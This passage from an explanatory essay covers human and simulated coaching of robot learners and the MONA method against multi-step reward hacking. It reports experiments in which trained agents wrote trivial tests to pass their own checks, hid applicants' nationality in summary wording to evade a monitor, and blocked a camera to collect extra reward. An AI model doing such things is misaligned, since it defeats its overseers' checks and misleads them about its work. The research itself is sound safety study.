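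In most of the experiments, a route-planning program supplied the answers. The robot learned the task from 350 to 500 answers, while the same learner made no useful progress without guidance. The robot needed almost ten times as many simple good-or-bad verdicts to perform as well, but only 50 to 100 demonstrations, probably because heading straight for the goal works well in that environment.

For the final test, Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 answers themselves in under 40 minutes, about one every five seconds. They trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a physical ANYmal, which got through several obstacle courses with few collisions and some minor scrapes. They attribute the scrapes to the simulator's simplified model of the robot's body. They give no success rate for the physical robot, so its performance can't be compared with the simulated figures. The robot also did not learn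 on the course, so the test was of how well a finished policy transfers, not how well a person can coach the physical robot.

A simulated sensor fault gives some idea of what could go wrong. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's laser scanner readings by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72% and its collision rate rose from 2% to 24%. Another 500 answers from the planning program raised success to 82%. In a very different building with narrow corridors, the same kind of feedback did not help, because the robot needed much larger changes of direction than the network could learn reliably.

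### What simulated coaches leave out

Programmed coaches let researchers repeat an experiment many times under the same conditions, but they can be unrealistically good. In the first D-COACH paper, the simulated teacher was a policy that had already learned the task from a human. It compared its own action with the learner's and gave a correction with probability

P = α · exp(−τt)

where t counts the time steps, α is 0.6, and τ is small enough that the corrections fade slowly. In a car-racing game at 20.5 frames a second, this comes to about 12 fresh corrections a second at the start, each covering steering, acceleration and braking. The formula includes no reaction delay.

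Ten people also coached the learner, after about five minutes of practice. In a pole-balancing task, they got worse results than an error-free simulated teacher. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues attribute this to human mistakes and to the simplicity of their teacher model. But the learner's step size was also ten times as large with human teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coach. A person can coach well given more time. An experienced teacher trained the racing car for about 75 minutes, and the car averaged 903, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game.

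The researchers also made the simulated teacher give some wrong corrections. A learner that stored and reused corrections did better when 20% of them were wrong than a learner without this memory did when all of them were correct. However, the errors were random, unlike those of a person who misunderstands the task.

A simulated coach can even be programmed to be short-sighted. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used action biasing to combine Deep TAMER with a built-in reward. They modelled a coach who gives only positive or negative signals, reacts late, often says nothing and eventually stops. In the maze experiment in a short version of the paper, the coach commented on 20% of steps during the first 30 attempts. The combined method beat its baselines, even after the feedback stopped.

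But this coach gave +1 whenever the agent got closer to the goal, measured in squares across and down, and −1 otherwise. At the wall, it would criticise the robot for leaving S0 and praise it for turning back at S1. This feedback repeats the short-sighted reward that a human coach is supposed to correct. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* also objects to the distance rule, but because people tend towards praise and change their standards as the learner changes.

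The team then built a small car that explored a real maze while its camera filmed a person's face, and a program inferred the reward from the person's expressions. According to a poster on *DQN-TAMER*, the car could use this feedback even though the program sometimes misread the face. This was a demonstration that changed the robot, the coach and the feedback channel at once.

Programmed and human coaches can give similar results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) compared agents trained by an artificial trainer with agents trained by 11 people and found no significant difference in the reward they collected (p = 0.40). The people began with different ideas of the task, but their agents ended up behaving similarly. From about the 150th attempt, the agents relied mainly on what they had already learned, so differences between coaches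 may have had little time to affect the results. With so few people, the test could also have missed a moderate difference.

### When people step in, and how well they steer

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied what people do during takeovers in *Q-OIL*. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The arm learned from a sparse reward and from their takeovers, much as in HIL-SERL. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the people's.

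Earlier simulated coaches often stepped in when the robot's latest action was poor. Real people did not follow this pattern, and the quality of the robot's action was almost the same whether or not they took over. They stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress for a while. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated coach on this principle, which takes over with one probability if

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

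and with another probability otherwise. V is the reference value function, and k and δ set how long the coach waits and how much progress is enough.

This coaching program would be useful at the wall. If the only reward is the 10 for reaching the goal, then with γ = 0.9 the values from S0 to S4 are 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The value rises at every step of the detour, including the first, and stays the same if the robot does not move. The program would therefore leave the robot alone during the detour and would tend to take over if it stood still. These values come from the reference policy, which must already have solved the task.

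People's corrections were much less reliable than their reasons for stepping in. By the reference estimates, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, where guessing would give 50%. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from success than before. A typical action during a takeover implied a route to the goal about three times as long as the best one, compared with about twice as long in people's ordinary demonstrations.

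The reference policy may undervalue a sound alternative, such as gripping an object from the other side, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often had a different solution in mind. The people also steered with a simple controller while watching two camera views on a screen. These figures are still a reason for caution about methods such as Recap that treat every action in a takeover as good, although Recap used expert operators on physical arms.

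The choice of simulated coach can also change which learning method looks best. Four people supervised six methods on two of the simulated tasks, and three programmed coaches then did the same. The six methods ranked in the same order under the progress-based coach as under the people. A coach that took over at random favoured HIL-SERL's approach more than people did, and a coach that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. The match is encouraging but rests on only six methods. The progress-based coach predicted individual takeovers poorly, since a person had stepped in at only about one in six of the moments it picked.

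Q-OIL, the learning method that came out of this study, gives a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover but stops that bonus from raising the value of earlier steps. Otherwise the robot would be rewarded for getting stuck, because the coach would then take over and trigger the bonus. In a grid test that let the bonus spread to earlier steps, the agent stopped making progress towards the goal. On a physical Franka arm, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10% to 50% higher than with competing methods. One person supervised those trials, so it is unknown whether the eight people's habits would be the same with a physical arm.

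### Which gap each study crosses

The studies with the most direct comparisons come first in this table:

| What changes | Study | Robot | Coach | Task length | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Mathewson and Pilarski | Simulated and physical Nao | Person | Continuous elbow movement | Training performance | Human reward may help |
| Robot, and the coach's experience | Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2019 | Simulated and physical Duckiebot | Ten people, then one experienced teacher | Up to 1,000 steps in simulation | Driving reward, then training time | Good physical driving after 6 min |
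| Coach | Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2018 | Simulated pole and cart | Program and ten people | One balancing attempt | Reward over time | Worse with people |
| Coach | Teegavarapu and colleagues | Simulated arm | Three programs and four people | Up to about 400 steps | Ranking of six methods | One program matched people's ranking |
| Both | MacGlashan and colleagues | Simulated grid, physical TurtleBot | Program, then a researcher | Steps of 33 ms on the TurtleBot | Observation | Five behaviours, under 2 min each |
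| Both | Arakawa and colleagues | Simulated maze, physical car | Program, then a person's face | One trip through a maze | Reward, then observation | Better than baselines in simulation |
| Both | Schiavi and colleagues | Simulated and physical ANYmal | Program, then the researchers | 5 to 15 m in simulation | Success rate, then observation | Few collisions on real courses |
| Neither | Knox and colleagues | Physical Nexi | Researcher | Steps of 1.5 to 2.5 s | Training time | Five behaviours, 7 to 39 min each |

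Evidence comparing simulated and physical robots is weakest for tasks that require a temporary loss of reward. Hirokawa's pendulum task is one of these, but people coached the simulated arm for five times as many attempts as the physical one. No matched comparison with a simulated robot seems to exist for tasks that last several minutes, like Recap's espresso and laundry tasks.

### Why a physical robot is harder to coach

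A coach's reaction time matters more when the robot's steps are short. Coaches usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, a range that spans 18 of the TurtleBot's decisions but at most two of Nexi's. A simulator can wait for feedback before the next step, as it did for the people who trained the virtual dog, but a swinging pendulum or a moving car keeps moving while the coach reacts.

The robot's delay adds to the coach's. Suppose the robot at the wall switches from staying to leaving, but its wheels take half a second to respond. After 0.4 seconds the coach sees it still standing there, and half a second later presses "bad". Nexi's program applied each verdict to the period from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds earlier. The robot's command was already to leave during that period, so the program would count the "bad" against leaving, which is what the coach wanted.

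Knox and colleagues made Nexi's time steps long so that the coach had time to see each action. Forward moves lasted 1.5 seconds and turns 2.5 seconds. This made the robot less agile, since it could travel up to 11 centimetres or turn up to about 21 degrees before it could choose another action.

The coach and the robot may also have different information about the situation. A simulated coach usually reads the same exact state as the learner, while a person beside a physical robot sees things that its sensors miss. Nexi's alarm alerted the coach when this had happened. A more thorough remedy is to show the coach only what the robot senses. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment by Crick and others in which people who saw the robot's limited view controlled it less well, but their demonstrations taught it better.

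Physical robots also need resetting, which the supervisor did by hand in the Q-OIL trials. Many of the behaviours that people taught Nexi and the TurtleBot need no resetting because they have no fixed end. The robot follows an object or keeps its distance from it, and the coach moves the object to create the next situation. Such trials therefore provide little evidence about tasks that end at a goal.

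A physical robot's mistakes can also cause damage. Nexi's remote had a button that stopped the robot at once, and the Q-OIL team kept its arm inside a safety box. Schiavi and colleagues collected their feedback on random movements, which would be reckless with a physical robot among real obstacles. Their simulated robot practised for up to about 700,000 steps. At one step a second, a physical robot would walk for more than eight days and suffer wear and collisions. The sessions with Nexi and the TurtleBot were too short for wear to matter much.

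A human coach gets tired with either kind of robot, and removes one of simulation's main advantages, the ability to run faster than real time. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues say that stress and fatigue limit how long people can help, and they measured their simulated training at normal speed. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the effort by detecting the brain's response to an error, so the coach did not have to press anything. The detector was about 91% accurate with seven people and a simulated robot, and the team then moved to a physical robot. In *CueLearner*, a network learned to imitate the coach from 500 answers, so the coach could stop after 40 minutes while the simulated robot went on practising.

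## The case for keeping the agent short-sighted

Some AI safety researchers would keep an agent short-sighted on purpose, rather than treat short-sightedness as a handicap that a coach makes up for. They worry that a capable agent could find a long plan that earns a high reward but that people would not want and would not understand well enough to stop. Training that never connects an action with later rewards gives the agent no incentive to learn such plans. People then have to supply the foresight by approving the actions they expect to turn out well.

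### What a short-sighted agent asks of its coach

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) discusses keeping agents short-sighted as one of several ways to make them act as their users intend. It names TAMER and COACH as the two main short-sighted methods. The short-sightedness that keeps the robot at the wall could also keep a more capable agent from disabling the system that monitors it, because doing so might bring a reward only after several steps. Leike and colleagues say only that short-sighted agents might be less prone to such problems.

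The coach does not need to be able to perform the task. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a person who can't do a backflip could still use TAMER or COACH to teach one. But the coach must know which movements lead to a backflip, because the agent will not work that out. This limits the agent's ingenuity and makes the coach responsible for avoiding harm that appears only later. Leike and colleagues think short-sighted learning may be enough for tasks in which people can easily tell which actions lead to good results.

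They preferred reward modelling, in which a program learns from feedback what the user wants and a far-sighted agent works out how to achieve it. The user then only has to judge outcomes. At the wall, the user would approve of the robot being on the far side, and the robot would find the detour. But it might also find a way to merely appear to be there.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the safety argument into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It addresses a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps that work only in combination. It does not deal with single-step hacks, in which one bad action earns the reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user.

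In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. MONA drops all of those and adds an approval, so the agent maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, which can be the built-in one. The approval r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a coach or a program.

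Suppose the robot at the wall can also put a sticker over the sensor that detects the goal. It earns nothing for this, but one step later the covered sensor triggers the reward of 10 and the attempt ends. The coach weighs the future with γ = 0.9 and approves each action according to the prospects it leads to. She sees no point in the sticker, so she rates it like standing still:

| Action at the wall | Built-in reward | Return at γ = 0.9 | Coach's approval | MONA's total |
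|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | −1 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Stay for a step | 0 | 5.58 | 5.58 | 5.58 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 9 | 5.58 | 5.58 |

The returns for leaving and staying are calculated for a robot that then completes the detour. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot covers the sensor, but with MONA it leaves the wall, even though the coach never recognised the sticker as a trick.

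After each attempt, MONA cuts the record into single steps, adds the approval to each, and treats every step as a complete attempt, so later reward cannot reinforce using the sticker. If the robot covers the sensor by accident, it still receives the reward of 10, but this counts only towards what the robot did in the step when the reward arrived. In ordinary training, the 10 would also count towards covering the sensor.

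Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about incentives. In their framework, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its objective by affecting that thing. An ordinary agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the coach about what it is doing now.

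MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the future value under that policy. If the approval instead equals the future value under an expert's own policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. For example, suppose a coach would hesitate at the wall half the time. Under her policy, S0 is worth 5.64, so staying totals 5.07 and leaving totals 6.2, and the robot she trains leaves at once. A robot that imitated her would hesitate half the time too. Both results concern performance on the built-in reward, so they do not show that the reward is right.

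### What the coach may look at

For MONA to work, the approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. Among the options Farquhar and colleagues describe, one of the safest is for the overseer to imagine finishing the task herself and ask whether the action would help. A less restrictive option is to estimate how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. She could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might spot a trick that will earn a high reward and bet on it. If she plays out the rest of the task for real and computes the approval from the reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with no gain in safety.

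By this standard, Recap's method of training robot arms is not short-sighted, because its labels come from a value function trained on how whole attempts ended. If a trick fooled the person judging success, the steps leading up to it could therefore get higher labels.

TAMER's coaches usually see the immediate result of an action before they press a button. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author (not the Shah who worked on E-COACH), considers seeing that much acceptable. In the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, he recommends showing the overseer the next state when an agent operates a computer, because this seems safe and should prevent silly mistakes.

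### Tests with language models and a grid world

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. None involved a robot, and no person gave the approval. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each attempt had two steps. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

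In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. If the problem was to count something in a list, for example, the model could cheat by testing only an empty list and writing a program that always returned 0.

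The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, on 649 problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The model trained with MONA had also tried writing trivial tests during training, but it did not learn to keep doing so.

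The approval may have helped more than its instructions suggest. In a 2025 interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why a short-sighted model would avoid easy tests if they scored as well as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the program rating the tests probably had a slight preference for thorough ones, and that the team had not tried a rater that looked only at correctness. He considers that preference realistic, since a person would also find trivial tests odd. But the experiment therefore provides little evidence about an overseer who cannot tell the two kinds of test apart at all.

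The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without considering nationality. The model summarised each application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitoring program penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

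Over five runs, ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly, with monitoring penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to hide nationality in its wording. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, its summary described the English applicant's finances more sceptically than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score fell sharply. MONA's model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

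The researchers then made the approval depend on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the decision's success as the approval for the summary. Although training was still short-sighted, the model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy used that tone to make its decision.

The third setting was a 4 by 4 grid, with attempts of up to 50 steps. The agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Each box in the hole added 1 to the reward, and each step subtracted 0.01. The researchers calculated the overseer's approval from the values of a policy that solved the task properly, so the approval depended on having the right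 answer in advance.

With this approval, a fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that also optimised over many future steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the short-sighted agent often failed at the task. Letting it optimise over a few steps restored good performance, and at some intermediate horizons it still didn't block the camera. Very noisy approval was worse than none at preventing tampering, although without approval the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

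A neural network trained with MONA also learned the proper behaviour, even when it started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA can therefore remove a trick the agent already knows as well as keep it from learning one.

### What MONA gives up

MONA earned less measured reward in all three settings. In two of them the researchers wanted this, because the extra reward came from using nationality or pushing in a second box. In the coding task, the lower reward came with better programs. But the researchers designed these tasks so that the reward was wrong in a known way. If the reward is right, an agent that ignores later reward can only do worse, unless the approval is perfect.

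Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the possible loss with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game baffled strong players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained on such players' approval would have been unlikely to learn it. Filan, who follows computer Go, points out that commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and that some other surprising moves make sense to people after about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass that player. This experiment would measure the loss directly, in a game where the reward is known to be right.

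Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually still detect and fix those systems' reward hacking. They also do not claim that MONA always prevents reward hacking, since an agent may take the first step of a reward hack because that step looks good by itself. Looking further ahead does not always earn more reward. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

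### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo against training of this kind. Ngo's main objection is that approval moves the hardest part of the task onto people. If an agent sends an email, a coach who gives approval has to decide at once whether sending it was wise. With ordinary reinforcement learning, she can give the email a reward of 0 and wait for the reply, because the agent will connect the reward for the reply with the email. When nobody knows the value of individual actions in a task, Ngo expects the coach to judge each action by predicting its outcome, in which case she might as well look at the actual outcome.

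He also doubts that the resulting agent would be safer. Any set of approvals M(s, a) has an equivalent reward that would lead a far-sighted agent to the same best policy:

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × the largest M(s′, a′) in the next state

At the wall, with the far-sighted coach's totals as M, this gives 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1 for leaving and 5.58 − 0.9 × 6.2 = 0 for staying, which are the built-in rewards. So if approval can prevent a bad plan, some reward could prevent it too.

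Shah replied in the discussion of the essay that someone has to predict which actions will turn out well, because nobody can wait a hundred years before giving feedback. He argued that people cannot yet trust the agent to make that prediction. He accepted that an equivalent reward exists but saw no reason to use it, since people have already decided which actions deserve credit when they give approval, and the agent would have to work that out again from the reward.

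His stronger point is that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat in a racing game that circled endlessly to collect points. A person asked about each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo did not accept the comparison, arguing that a supervisor who can notice the circling can also penalise it through the reward.

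The positive circuits in the frog's maze support Shah on this point, at least for simple tasks. People seem to be better at judging actions than at designing rewards that will be added up. But every coach in that maze could see the route to the water. Ngo had this limit in mind when he said approval suits tasks where people already know what the agent should do and only have to push it in that direction.

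Ngo also argues that approval could reward the plans it is meant to prevent. In a later part of the discussion, *Many quasi-independently predicted approval judgments must cohere into a dangerous policy*, he responds to the suggestion that a dangerous policy would need many separate approvals to fit together by chance. He argues that they would fit together because each depends on the same prediction. If the supervisor approves whatever helps the agent reach valuable states, and more power helps it do so, she will approve of it gaining power at every step. Shah answered that she would disapprove when she saw what the agent was doing.

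Shah and Ngo also disagreed about whether the supervisor may watch a whole attempt before approving its steps. Shah thought this was acceptable, but Ngo objected that if the last state fooled the supervisor, she would approve all the steps that led to it, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would have reinforced them. The loan experiment later supported his concern, because the trick returned as soon as approval depended on outcomes. Shah's later method does not allow approval that depends on outcomes.

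They agreed that an agent with short-sighted training may still think about the future. To predict a far-sighted coach's approval, it may have to reason about distant consequences. It could also plan for goals that its training never rewarded. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes one step now to commit its later selves to such a goal. Training gives the agent no incentive to do this but does not prevent it.

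By the end, both thought their main disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah expected that overseers, perhaps people assisted by other AI systems, would be more capable than the agents they train and could approve of good reasoning directly. Ngo thought this would be very hard.

### Criticism since MONA

In the 2025 interview, Filan extended Ngo's argument by dividing overseers according to how much they foresee. An overseer who does not notice that an action will lead to high reward later has no reason to approve the first step of a trick, and one who understands the whole trick rejects it. The dangerous overseer predicts the good result but misses the bad way of getting there, like someone who approves a company structure because it should make money and does not realise that the profits will come from fraud. Lindner agreed that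 MONA would fail in that case and that using a prediction market could lead to this situation. He thought it unlikely with a person who imagines the plan step by step.

A coach at the wall would make this mistake if she knew from earlier attempts that robots with a sticker on the sensor tend to score well, but didn't know why. She would then approve of the sticker because of the 10, and the total for covering the sensor would rise to 9.

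A reader of the blog post worried that the agent would learn to impress its judges without doing anything useful. Shah replied that he would not expect this from an agent less capable than a person. A careless overseer might approve of clicking the wrong link on a restaurant's website, but she would also approve of going back, so the agent would still book the table, though somewhat inefficiently. His answer is less reassuring for highly capable agents, for which the researchers designed MONA.

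Another reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. Shah agreed that these would be valuable. The team had tried more realistic settings, but at the time it could hardly get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Lindner also concedes that nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiment did. The results therefore show that the mechanism works where the researchers knew which trick to look for, but leave open how much useful performance an agent would lose under MONA elsewhere.

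### Where to put the foresight

A designer who wants a robot to get round the wall can let the robot plan ahead. With γ near 1 and a reward for reaching the goal, it may find routes that no coach thought of, as some of the frogs did when their usual route was blocked. But it will also pursue any mistake in the reward over as many steps as it can plan, and its coach has to detect the sticker or the loop of praise after the robot has found it.

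If the coach's signal supplies the foresight, the robot can keep γ at 0, and the sticker earns it nothing unless the coach approves. The robot then depends on the coach's foresight, and a coach who misses a later danger teaches the robot to walk into it. She also has to judge a great many actions. Longer steps would save her work, and Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent cannot cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. On a robot, a step could be a single motor command or a whole leg of the detour. If covering the sensor and collecting the 10 counted as one step, MONA would not protect against the trick.

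The designer can also have the robot add up its own rewards over a few steps and rely on the coach's approval for everything after that. Without approval, the robot at the wall would have to look five steps ahead for the detour to be worth taking, but only two for the sticker trick. A horizon long enough to make the coach unnecessary is therefore also long enough for the trick. With her approval, the robot needs to look only one step ahead to take the detour.

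Learning a model of the coach, as TAMER and GUIDE do, saves her the most work. But the model can be wrong in places she has never judged, and a robot that searches for high predicted approval will tend to find the actions that the model overrates. Leike and colleagues suggest that the user keep giving feedback while the agent learns, to correct the model where the agent exploits it. The harm from an error also depends on γ. A robot with γ at 0 takes a wrong action when it is somewhere the model is wrong, but with γ near 1 it may cross the whole room to get there.
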